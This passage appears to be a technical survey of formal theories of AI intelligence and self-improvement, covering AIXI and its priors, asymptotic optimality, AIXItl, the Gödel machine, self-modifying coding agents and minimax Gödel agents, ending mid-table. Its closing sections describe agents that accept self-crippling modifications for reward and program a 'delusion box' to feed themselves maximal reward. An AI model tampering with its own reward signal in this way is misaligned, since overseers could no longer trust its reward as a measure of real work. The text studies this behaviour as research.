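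AIXI follows the policy with the highest total reward over all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. This total is Υ if the agent and the measure use the same universal machine and count future rewards in the same way. AIXI then has the highest possible score by definition, so no self-modification can raise it.

This isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived Υ from an earlier ordering of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

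Any real program can in principle be improved. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a program that stores AIXI's response to every possible history of up to k cycles in a table and always takes the same action after that. If the rewards after cycle k count for at most 1% of the total, the program's score is within 0.01 of AIXI's. A larger table brings the score closer. With an infinite horizon, no computable policy reaches the maximum, so for every program there is another with a higher score. But no program can generate all these tables, because it would then compute AIXI, which is incomputable.

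### A different machine, a different ranking

The lengths of 10 and 12 bits in the example depend on the universal machine. On a machine where Alternation takes 13 bits and Slide takes 10, the policy that always climbs contributes 326 millionths and the alternating policy 254. This reverses the ranking, although both policies earn the same rewards as before.

Leike and Hutter show how extreme such reversals can be. A universal prior must give every computable environment some weight, but it can give nearly all the weight to one. For an AIXI built for one machine, we can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the same action as this AIXI, and 1 forever if it starts with any other. If a new measure gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, this AIXI scores at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, while every policy that starts with a different action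 scores at least 0.999.

An AIXI built for the new machine would start differently and get the top score. AIXI therefore scores highest for every machine, but it is a different agent each time. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, one can choose a universal prior that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

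They can even make all policies equal if the agent has a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the universal machine treats the first m bits of each program as a mask. If bit t of the mask is 1, the machine flips the agent's action in cycle t before passing it to the rest of the program. Each program comes with all 2^m masks, and these versions have equal weight. Whatever the agent does, the programs together receive every possible sequence of actions equally often, so its choices make no difference to its expected reward. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits.

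### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

A bad prior affects AIXI's behaviour as well as its score. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary computable policy. In the L/R example, where L always gives a reward of 0.5 and R might give 1, such a prior can make AIXI play L forever.

1. Start with AIXI's usual mixture of environments, ξ.
2. Define a punishing environment, ν. It produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ as long as the agent plays L. After the first R, it pays 0 forever.
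3. Form a new mixture that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps some weight.
4. Let AIXI plan with the new mixture.

While the agent plays L, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no percept changes their relative weights. After rescaling, ν has a weight of 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%, and ξ has the remaining 1%.

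The value of an action is the average future reward it leads to, between 0 and 1. Playing R has value 0 if ν is the true environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.0099. Playing L has a value of about 0.5 once the agent has seen the reward it gives. AIXI therefore plays L forever and never gets the evidence that could change its choice. A longer horizon doesn't help, as in the case where R might lead to a trap.

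The same argument works for any computable policy if AIXI expects an average reward of more than ε from following it. Below that level, AIXI would lose little by trying something else. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI also gets a third right, while random guessing would get half right on average. The argument fails for an agent with a horizon of one cycle, because later punishment cannot deter it.

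For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors, but AIXI has no such guarantee. Requiring that a machine can run ordinary programs with only a short interpreter doesn't exclude all bad machines, because the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run them if ε is 0.001. Leike and Hutter add that any such requirement needs a reference machine to begin with, so one must still choose a machine.

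### Better in every environment

One way to avoid weights is to call one policy better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better in this sense.

This can work for a small class of environments. For example, a third policy for Alternation and Slide, which alternates but starts with climb, earns 0.5 in Alternation and 0.333 in Slide. It is therefore better than both the policy that always climbs and the one that starts with rest, whichever machine is chosen.

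Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, so the result does not set AIXI apart. Suppose another policy were better than a policy π in this sense. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Define an environment that first reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action.

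For example, suppose one policy always climbs and another alternates, starting with a climb. They first differ in cycle 2, so an environment that rewards only agents that climb in that cycle gives more reward to the policy that always climbs.

Yampolskiy's claim that no change is strictly an improvement is correct for interactive agents, though it was too strong for sorting programs. Any change that raises a policy's expected reward in one computable environment lowers it in another. Self-improvement in an interactive agent therefore requires giving some environments more weight than others, and AIXI's weights depend on the choice of universal machine.

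### One life and one policy

An agent also has trouble measuring its own improvement. Suppose it changes its policy after 1,000 cycles and its average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The new policy may be better, or the environment may have started giving higher rewards at the same time. The old policy might even have gone on to earn 0.7. The agent has only one run, so it never sees what the old policy would have earned from cycle 1,001 on.

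A programmer can compare two sorting programs by running both on the same list. Comparing two policies this way would require resetting the environment or having two copies of it. Some learning methods assume this is possible, including one mentioned in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that tries out computable policies by repeated interaction, in environments that restart after a limited number of steps. Without restarts, an agent can only estimate what its old policy would have earned.

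An agent's rewards can rise without any change in its policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a policy is a function of the whole history, so one fixed policy can behave one way for the first 100 cycles and another way afterwards. The agent that explored for 80 cycles and then earned 1 in every cycle may have followed the same policy throughout. Its reward rose fivefold because it had learned something, and the policy already determined how it would use what it learned.

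Conversely, a better policy may earn less than the old one did if the environment becomes harder. A change in reward alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent's policy has improved.

### Agents that eventually do as well as possible

Another approach is to require only that an agent eventually learns to act optimally in every environment of a class. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares the value of a policy with the highest value any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between these values tends to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time tends to zero, which allows infinitely many mistakes as long as they become rare.

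These standards don't depend on the universal machine, but they are hard to meet. Hutter conjectured that AIXI met the weak one, but Laurent Orseau proved that it doesn't, because AIXI eventually stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments, at least if the discounting of future rewards is computable. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. To be strongly optimal there, a policy must stop making long runs of "down" after some cycle T. A second environment is the same until cycle T, but after that, an unbroken run of "down" long enough to take up a quarter of the discounted future unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". Making this run is worth 0.75, since the reward is 0 for the first quarter of the discounted future and 1 for the rest. The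 policy never makes such a run, so it gets at most 0.5 and never encounters the difference between the two environments.

No computable policy can meet even the weak standard, because a computable environment can compute each action the policy will take and give reward only for a different one. For some ways of valuing future rewards, no deterministic policy can meet it, even an uncomputable one. One of these gives the agent a horizon that grows in proportion to its age, a kind of horizon Hutter found appealing.

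Exploring at random helps an agent become strongly optimal. If it explores with probability 1/t in cycle t, for example, it explores less and less often but never stops. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses random exploration to construct an agent called Inq, which is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon doesn't keep growing. Inq considers expeditions of every length, each planned to reveal as much as possible about the environment. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take its next step. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring tends to zero.

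Leike shows that Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while, is not strongly optimal. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) gives a simpler method that is asymptotically optimal in a finite class of environments. An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior can fail to be asymptotically optimal even in a finite class.

Strong optimality again exposes the agent to traps. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that for any event, a strongly optimal agent will almost surely either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it no longer has any real chance of destroying itself. The proof assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, but the result holds for all known asymptotically optimal agents without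 this assumption.

A destroyed agent still counts as optimal, as does any agent in a trap it cannot escape. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a more modest aim. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor, while asking for help less and less often.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) took AIXI itself as the standard, partly because of this result about destruction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions and uses these predictions to estimate what will follow each choice, instead of searching through all possible futures.

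Self-AIXI has two mixtures, one over environments, as in AIXI, and one over policies that might describe its own behaviour. For each available action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action now and then acting as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. By its own estimate, this action is at least as good as the one it expected to take. The choice then becomes part of the history, so its predictions of itself improve too.

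Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI, measured under AIXI's mixture, tends to zero. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

The proof assumes that the mixture of policies includes Self-AIXI itself, and that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which limits how much worse its later choices can be after an action it would not normally take. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the Self-AIXI paper gives no example of a suitable mixture, and that the "sensible off-policy" condition essentially assumes the conclusion. Reflective oracles can provide the missing example. They are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that use the same device.

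To illustrate the remaining problem, Wyeth describes an agent that wants to reach another island and can swim well. Its best plan is to jump in and swim. But the agent doesn't know that it will swim once it is in the water. If it thinks it might let itself sink, it may never jump, and so never learn that it would have swum. AIXI does not have this particular problem, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them.

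Self-AIXI's rule for choosing an action never changes. The agent appears to improve itself because it gets better at choosing actions by learning about its own choices.

### Predicting only the reward

AIQI, the model-free agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, predicts how much reward will follow each action over the next H cycles and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small probability τ it picks an action at random instead. The agent can check each prediction only H cycles later, so it rotates among several predictors, each of which gets the result of its last prediction before making another.

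The paper proves that, in every environment of a class, AIQI can get within any chosen margin ε of the best available value and stay there. For example, if each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before it and the margin is 0.1, AIQI can do this by looking 66 cycles ahead, rounding its predictions down to the nearest thousandth, using 104 predictors and choosing at random once in 1,000 cycles.

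The main assumption is that AIQI's hypotheses include the true relationship between its actions and later rewards. This relationship depends on how AIQI itself will act, which in turn depends on its hypotheses. Reflective oracles again solve this circularity, so the agent is no more practical than AIXI. The same proof method works for a version of Self-AIXI with random exploration, without assuming that the agent is sensible off-policy. In the island example, the agent sometimes jumps by chance and finds out that it swims.

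AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from data that another agent produced. From such data, AIQI learns how much reward followed each action when the other agent made all the later choices. An excellent first action may look poor because the other agent chose badly afterwards. AIXI can use the same data to learn how the environment works and then plan its own later actions.

Random exploration is also dangerous if one of two actions is fatal. In the example above, AIQI would take the fatal action by chance about once in 2,000 cycles, so it would almost certainly die eventually, yet it would still count as within 0.1 of optimal. AIXI might avoid the fatal action forever, but like every deterministic policy it cannot guarantee a margin below 0.25 in all computable environments. AIQI therefore ranks above AIXI by the asymptotic standard but below it by Υ.

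## AIXItl, the Gödel machine and agents on a shared clock: counting computation time

Neither Υ nor the asymptotic standards account for the time an agent takes to choose an action. Hutter illustrates this with RSA, an encryption method whose public key is the product of two large primes. Anyone who can factor the key can read the messages. A short program can factor it by trying every divisor, so AIXI needs very little information to learn to decrypt. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but the environment doesn't change until the agent answers.

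Hutter considers this separation of data from computing time a key insight behind his theory. It also means that rewriting an agent to run a thousand times faster earns it no extra reward if its actions stay the same. AIXItl, his computable variant of AIXI, limits the computation time per cycle. In the Gödel machine and in a framework built from finite-state machines, the world keeps moving while the agent computes.

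### AIXItl: choosing among bounded programs

Hutter considers it insufficient to limit AIXI's environment programs to l bits and t steps, because the agent would still have to search every possible future up to its horizon. With 2^l times as much computing time, it would be superior to other agents that search exhaustively, but that is a low standard, since a chess player that searches exhaustively in a reasonable time plays very poorly.

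AIXItl instead limits the policies. In each cycle, it runs up to 2^l programs for at most t steps each and takes the action that one of them recommends. Each program keeps its work tape between cycles, like a persistent Turing machine, so it can reuse earlier calculations. Hutter doubts that any practically interesting AI system could work without such reuse.

Ideally, AIXItl would follow the program with the highest expected future reward under AIXI's mixture, but nothing can compute that value. Each program therefore outputs a rating w of its own future reward along with its action. To stop a program from winning every time by printing a huge number, Hutter admits only programs with a proof that they never overrate themselves. For every history h, a program p must satisfy:

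w(p, h) ≤ V(p, h)

Here V(p, h) is the expected reward from following p after h.

Such proofs are possible because V, like M(x), can be approximated from below. A program can run candidate environments for a fixed number of steps, add up the weighted rewards it has found and print the total as its rating. Running them for longer could only raise the total, so the rating never exceeds V. A program can always rate itself 0 if it cannot justify a higher rating.

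AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, go through all strings of a fixed length P and keep those that prove that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to t steps. A program that does not finish gets a rating of 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, add the resulting percept to the history and return to step 3.

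Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, or about a billion when l = 20 and t = 1,000. The setup takes on the order of P² · 2^P steps, or about 10³⁰⁷ for proofs of only 1,000 bits. After that, a lifetime of four billion cycles would take only about 4 × 10¹⁸ steps. Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs, so the setup would normally take most of the computation time.

### Which agents AIXItl beats

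Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that stays within the limits l and t and has a proof of length at most P. One program is effectively more or equally intelligent than another if its rating is at least as high after every history. AIXItl ranks first by construction because it always uses the highest rating available.

This is weaker than earning the most reward. Suppose two programs recommend different actions:

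| Program | Action | Rating | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 4 | 9 |
| B | right | 5 | 5 |

AIXItl turns right, although A would earn more. A might be a skilful program whose success is hard to prove. Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their choices with high ratings. He doubts that a very capable program could find good actions without any justification, but accepts that the justification might not yield a good estimate in the available time.

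AIXItl may earn less reward than the highest rating, even when no program overrates itself. Suppose program C can initially guarantee a total reward of 10, all of it after the first cycle. In the second cycle, C has time to establish only a rating of 1, while program D correctly rates itself at 2. AIXItl takes C's first action, then abandons C's plan for D's and may earn only 2. Hutter mentions a related difficulty in chess, where taking over another player's game halfway through is usually hard, but replacing a player between games is much easier.

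AIXItl treats computing time only as a limit of t steps. A program that answers in ten steps has no advantage over one that gives the same action and rating in t steps, and the environment stays paused until the slower one finishes. The rule for choosing a program never changes. AIXItl also models itself as separate from its environment, which makes it fail when it controls a robot in the simulated world Botworld.

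### A machine with one life

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a single life of T steps, though it may not know T in advance. Each elementary operation takes one step, and the environment can change during that step:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, and F is the fixed rule by which the hardware operates. The memory contains a clock, the latest input and output, and the program p.

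At first, p has two parts that share the machine's time. One interacts with the environment and may be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs that a rewrite of p would be useful. The utility function u is typically the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life, so a slow calculation can lower its value.

Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that starts with AIXItl as its problem solver, in an environment where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. During AIXItl's long setup, the machine receives no reward. If the machine's axioms describe the lever, a short proof can show that it should abandon the setup and start pressing. In Hutter's loop, the setup would not reduce the reward, because the first cycle would not begin until the setup had finished.

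The proof also helps because the machine has only one run and cannot try out both versions of itself. Schmidhuber points out that fully testing even one policy could take the machine's whole lifetime. Checking a finished proof usually takes far less time, and the proof lets the machine compare the two futures before committing to either.

### Proofs about its own code

The proof searcher starts with axioms about the hardware, the rewards, the environment, the utility function and the initial contents of memory, as well as standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. One hardware axiom might state that the instruction pointer, which marks the next instruction, increases by 1 at each step unless the program jumps. A reward axiom might state that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11.

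The axioms describe the program that contains them, including the proof searcher. This circularity is harmless because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

AIXItl's setup checks every string that might be a proof. The Gödel machine instead runs programs that write proofs and, as in Levin's search, gives shorter programs more time. It can therefore find a long proof much sooner if a short program generates it. These programs can extend a proof only with axioms, valid inferences and observations of the machine's own memory, so every step they add is true if the axioms are true.

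A Gödel machine takes time to observe its own memory, and the memory may change in the meantime. Each observation therefore has a time stamp. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a program requests at step 7,770,000 the contents of four bits. The resulting theorem gives their contents at step 7,775,555, because the preparations take 5,555 steps.

To justify a rewrite, the searcher has to prove a statement of this form about some future step t₁:

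u(switch at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

A checking routine then checks that t₁ has not already passed. If there is enough time, it waits until t₁ and hands control to the new program, which may overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher.

### Switching now or continuing to search

If the machine doesn't switch, it continues to run p, which may find a better rewrite later. The value of not switching includes that possibility, so proving that a rewrite is better than the current way of acting isn't enough to justify switching.

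Suppose the machine has 900,000 steps left and earns 0.01 per step. Rewrite A would double this to 0.02 but would delete the proof searcher. If the machine continues to search, it will eventually find rewrite B, which earns 0.04 per step:

| Further steps until it finds B | Total reward if it switches to A now | Total reward if it waits for B |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| 600,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
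| 700,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 |

The machine should reject A in the first case and accept it in the last. In the middle case, the totals are equal, so the required statement is false. Schmidhuber also describes a version with ≥ in place of >, which would allow the switch.

A version of A that kept the searcher would be better. If the searcher still found B after 300,000 steps, the machine would earn 0.02 per step until then and 0.04 afterwards, for a total of 30,000. The machine should then switch at once, even though it would later find a better program than A.

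In his global optimality theorem, Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the search to produce another. The proof takes only a few lines because the statement that justifies a rewrite already contains this comparison. The utility of switching depends on everything the new program will do, including any changes it makes to itself, so the comparison also covers later rewrites, and no separate system is needed to approve them.

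The theorem applies to actual rewards only if the axioms are true as well as consistent. For example, an axiom might be that a lever will always give a reward, when in fact the lever is about to break. That axiom could be consistent with all the others, and the machine could still make a bad rewrite by using it to prove that it should delete everything except the code for pressing the lever.

The meaning of "global" is also limited here. A program that would earn 1 per step doesn't affect the comparison if the current search would not find it within the machine's lifetime. Schmidhuber describes the result as optimal relative to the available resources and the initial search strategy. The result doesn't guarantee that the machine will find the best program, or that it will ever rewrite itself.

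### How hard the proofs are

In the example, the table shows when the search would find B, but a real machine would have to prove something about the results of a search it had not yet carried out. Schmidhuber replies that the machine does not need to know the two utilities, only which is higher. If a small change makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and affects nothing else, the benefit may be easy to prove whatever the search eventually finds.

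He expects the benefits of limited rewrites to be easier to prove in general. In another example, it is 8 pm, the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should leave now and work out the details later.

Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom the machine is named, showed that any consistent formal system with ordinary arithmetic and a mechanical way to check proofs leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber notes that environments and utility functions can be constructed so that no rewrite has the required proof. The machine would then never replace its initial program, but would still spend part of its time searching for a proof. In other cases, a proof exists but takes too long to find.

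Schmidhuber argues that people could not do much better than a Gödel machine when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, but people often adopt useful changes without proving anything. A programmer can install a faster program after trying it on a few thousand inputs, whereas a Gödel machine needs axioms from which the expected benefit follows. Someone has to supply those axioms, though they may be probabilistic.

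If it finds the proofs, the machine can change almost all of its software. It might give the problem solver a larger share of the time, add useful theorems to its axioms or delete its proof searcher. With a lifetime of 100 years, it might spend ten of them building faster hardware. It can replace its utility function, but only if the change raises expected utility under the current function.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the Gödel machine to a formal model of self-improving language models. Its approach is more restrictive because it supplies the axioms and utility function from outside as read-only data.

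Lu proves that self-modification cannot make an uncomputable function computable. The proof also applies to a Gödel machine in a computable environment, because the machine's state includes both its program and its proof searcher.

### Testing rewrites instead of proving them

Several systems since 2025 have replaced the proof with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive and had it change its own code, usually in response to a task it had failed. It then tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. The language model and the rules for managing the archive stayed fixed. The Huxley–Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by the results of its descendants. According to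 *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine under certain assumptions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also let an agent compare its attempts at two tasks, or its own attempt with another agent's. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, whose scores *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports, edits its own codebase too:

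| System | Test | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | SWE-bench, subset | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, full | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
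| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

SWE-bench consists of problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The last four rows come from Liu and colleagues, who used the same language model and number of tests for both systems. Differences between other rows may be due to the language models used. Testing works here because every version can attempt the same tasks, which is impossible in a Gödel machine's single life.

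The gains do not show that the agents understood their mistakes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined 145 rewrites from the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs. The rewrites fixed the failure that prompted them in 8.3% of cases and the same agent's other failures in 11.6%. The paper also simulated rewrites whose average effect was zero, with the system still selecting among the results. The best SWE-bench score in these simulations had a median of 51%, close to the actual 50%. Selection could therefore account for the improvement, though this doesn't rule out other explanations.

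### Two machines in step

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers put the agent and environment on a shared clock. Both are Moore machines, which are finite-state machines whose output depends only on their current state. At every tick, each machine produces an output that becomes the other's input at the next tick. A fixed table determines each machine's next state from its current state and input.

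An agent can spend several ticks on a calculation by moving through a series of states. At each tick it still produces an output, such as its previous action or a provisional answer, and the environment responds. The environment must also produce a percept at every tick, so it cannot take longer and longer to respond.

For example, suppose a light points left or right and changes sides every ten ticks. The agent earns 1 for each tick in which its action matches the light. An agent that takes four ticks to compute each answer, and repeats its old action in the meantime, earns 6 between changes. An agent that needs only one tick earns 9. In Hutter's loop, both would earn the same because the light would not change while they computed.

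Zimmermann and colleagues use this difference to separate adaptation from self-improvement. An agent adapts when past observations lead it to a better action for the same situation, as when it learns to match the light after doing the opposite. It improves itself when an internal self-modification lets it find the same action more quickly, for example by cutting its calculation from four ticks to one.

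The Moore machine's table never changes, so it cannot literally rewrite itself. It can only move to states from which it responds faster.

### The smallest worst loss

To compare agents, the framework needs a set of agents, a set of environments and a score for every pair. An agent's loss in an environment is the difference between its score and the best score that any agent in the set achieves there. Zimmermann and colleagues define a Gödel agent as one whose largest loss is as small as possible:

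Gödel agent = arg min{A} max{E} (best score in E − score of A in E)

In this example, there are three agents and two environments:

| Agent | Score in E₁ | Score in E₂ | Loss in E₁ | Loss in E₂ | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second specialist | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Generalist | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The generalist is the Gödel agent. Its definition does not mention proofs or self-modification, and the paper leaves open the agent's exact relationship to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

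Unlike Υ, the definition does not need a universal prior. If E₁ had 90% of the weight in an average, the first specialist would beat the generalist by 9.2 to 6.9. But the minimax ranking depends on which agents are available. Adding an agent that scores 16 in E₁ and 0 in E₂ raises the best score in E₁ to 16. The largest losses become 6 for the first specialist, 9 for the generalist and 8 for the new agent. The first specialist is now the Gödel agent, although its scores and the generalist's have not changed.

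With finitely many agents and environments, at least one Gödel agent exists. If both sets are infinite and the scores are bounded, there may be none, but for any positive margin, some agent has a worst loss within that margin of the greatest lower bound over all agents.

The framework also offers a way to avoid choosing a horizon. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest scoring an agent by its probability of avoiding some bad state forever. They use an insurance company as an example, with an initial capital of 1 and premiums of 0.2 per unit of time. Claims arrive every two units of time on average and have an average size of 0.2. Both the intervals and the sizes follow exponential distributions. The probability that the company ever runs out of money is then:

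0.5 · e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.04

The company has a 96% chance of surviving forever, and this number doesn't depend on an arbitrary final date. Survival alone is a poor measure for many tasks, because a robot that survives by doing nothing might get the highest score. The paper presents such goals as a complement to ordinary ones.

### A test with random agents

Zimmermann and colleagues tried the definition in a small simulation. They generated 500 random environments, each with five states, four possible inputs and six possible outputs. Each state had a random score from 0 to 10. For every agent size from two to eight states, they drew 100,000 random agents, ran each in every environment for 100 steps and calculated its average score per step.

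The best agent's estimated worst loss fell as the number of states increased, but each additional state helped less. All the estimates were between 5.4 and 6, so even the best agent did much worse than a specialist in at least one environment.

The smaller gains at larger sizes may partly come from the sampling. A two-state agent has 12 entries in its transition table and two outputs, which allows 2¹² × 4² = 65,536 designs for a fixed starting state. A sample of 100,000 can include most of them. An eight-state agent has 8⁴⁸ × 4⁸ possible designs, or about 10⁴⁸, so the sample almost certainly misses the best ones. Missing them affects both the search for a Gödel agent and the estimated best score in each environment, so the true losses could be higher or lower.

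Some of the environments may also contain traps. If every transition was equally likely, the chance that all four inputs lead from a state back to itself is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, so we would expect about four such states among the 2,500 in the simulation. A minimax measure can depend heavily on a few environments like these, however well an agent does in the rest.

The experiment compared agents of different sizes and did not measure whether any agent became faster during its 100 steps, so it doesn't test self-improvement. The paper describes the result as small and preliminary.

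### Is improvement just the same action sooner?

Zimmermann and colleagues' two definitions combine what changes with what causes the change. Separating these reveals two cases that neither definition covers:

| | Because of past observations | Because of an internal self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | **Adaptation:** a driver learns to avoid a blocked road | A chess program rewrites its search and finds a better move in the same time |
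| Same action sooner | A route planner stores the answers to frequent requests | **Self-improvement:** a program rewrites a slow subroutine |

The chess program has surely improved itself, although it takes as long as before and makes a different move. Most of the Gödel machine's possible rewrites also change more than its speed. For example, it might change its problem solver so that it carries out experiments that lead to better actions later.

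An improvement can even make an agent slower. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine modified its agents to attempt a task several times and use a language model to pick the best solution. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that improve during use by changing their internal state from those that use more computation on an answer. The second kind can produce a better answer by taking longer, without any lasting change to the system.

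Acting sooner can also be worse. A train that opens its doors before it reaches the platform takes the right action too early. If the agent is still waiting for important information, a quick choice may do more harm than a delay.

On a shared clock, it is hard to distinguish a better action from a faster one. Two ticks after the light changes from left to right, the slow agent still outputs "left", while the fast one already outputs "right". At that tick, the fast agent has therefore chosen a better action in the same situation. We can say it gave the same action sooner only if we treat the whole ten-tick period as one situation.

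The framework's score avoids this difficulty because it adds up what happens at every tick, so it counts a gain whether it comes from speed, a better choice or a useful delay. It does not count some other improvements, such as using less memory. Two Moore machines with the same outputs get the same score even if one has ten states and the other a million. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a more realistic version should also count the space states take up and the time needed to access large storage devices.

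## Agents that can rewrite their own policy or goals

A Gödel machine needs a proof before it may rewrite itself. Another model treats self-modification as an ordinary action, which the agent takes whenever it expects a better result. In Hutter's loop, an action affects only the environment. In this model, an action can also select the program that will choose the next action.

### The Simpleton Gambit

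*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) lets an agent modeled on AIXI modify its own code. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the program that will replace it in the next cycle. The environment can read this program but cannot change it, so the reward can depend on the agent's code as well as its actions.

In the "Simpleton Gambit", the environment offers the agent a very high reward for turning itself into a program that can only repeat one default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility-maximizing agent accepts, because the reward exceeds anything else it could get. Suppose the agent has 100 cycles left and would receive 0.5 in each, a total of 50. If the environment gives a simpleton 0.9 per cycle, the total for becoming one is 90. Expected reward is the model's only standard, so the simpleton is the better agent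 here, although it can no longer learn or plan.

The agent may be wrong about the offer, and a simpleton cannot change back. If a simpleton earns nothing when the offer is not genuine, the agent in this example should accept only if it thinks the probability that the offer is genuine is above 50/90, or about 56%. An agent that accepts by mistake loses all later reward, as it would by choosing the wrong door in HeavenHell.

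### The delusion box

An agent that cannot change its program may still be able to change its percepts. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, places a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box. The box runs this program on whatever the environment returns, and the agent receives the result. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged.

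The agent does not know beforehand that the box exists, but it can find out by exploring. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward per cycle it would earn without using the box. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so an agent that seeks reward would program the box to report 1 every time. Ring and Orseau compare its two options, here in reward per cycle:

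- Using the box yields at least P(DB) · 1, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists.
- Not using it yields at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1, since the agent gets r̄ if the box exists and can't get more than 1 if it doesn't.

The agent therefore uses the box if

P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB)

Collecting the terms gives P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1, and so

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If the agent already earns 0.9 per cycle, the threshold rises to about 0.91.

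The agent may switch earlier, because the calculation assumes the worst case for using the box. It assumes that if there is no box, trying to use one yields no reward and honest work yields the maximum. If honest work yields a reward of 0.5 whether or not the box exists, the agent switches as soon as P(DB) exceeds 0.5. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine's proofs would not prevent this. A proof that a rewrite increases reward does not show that the reward is genuine.

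### Four kinds of agent

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that choose actions in the same way but maximize different things:

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
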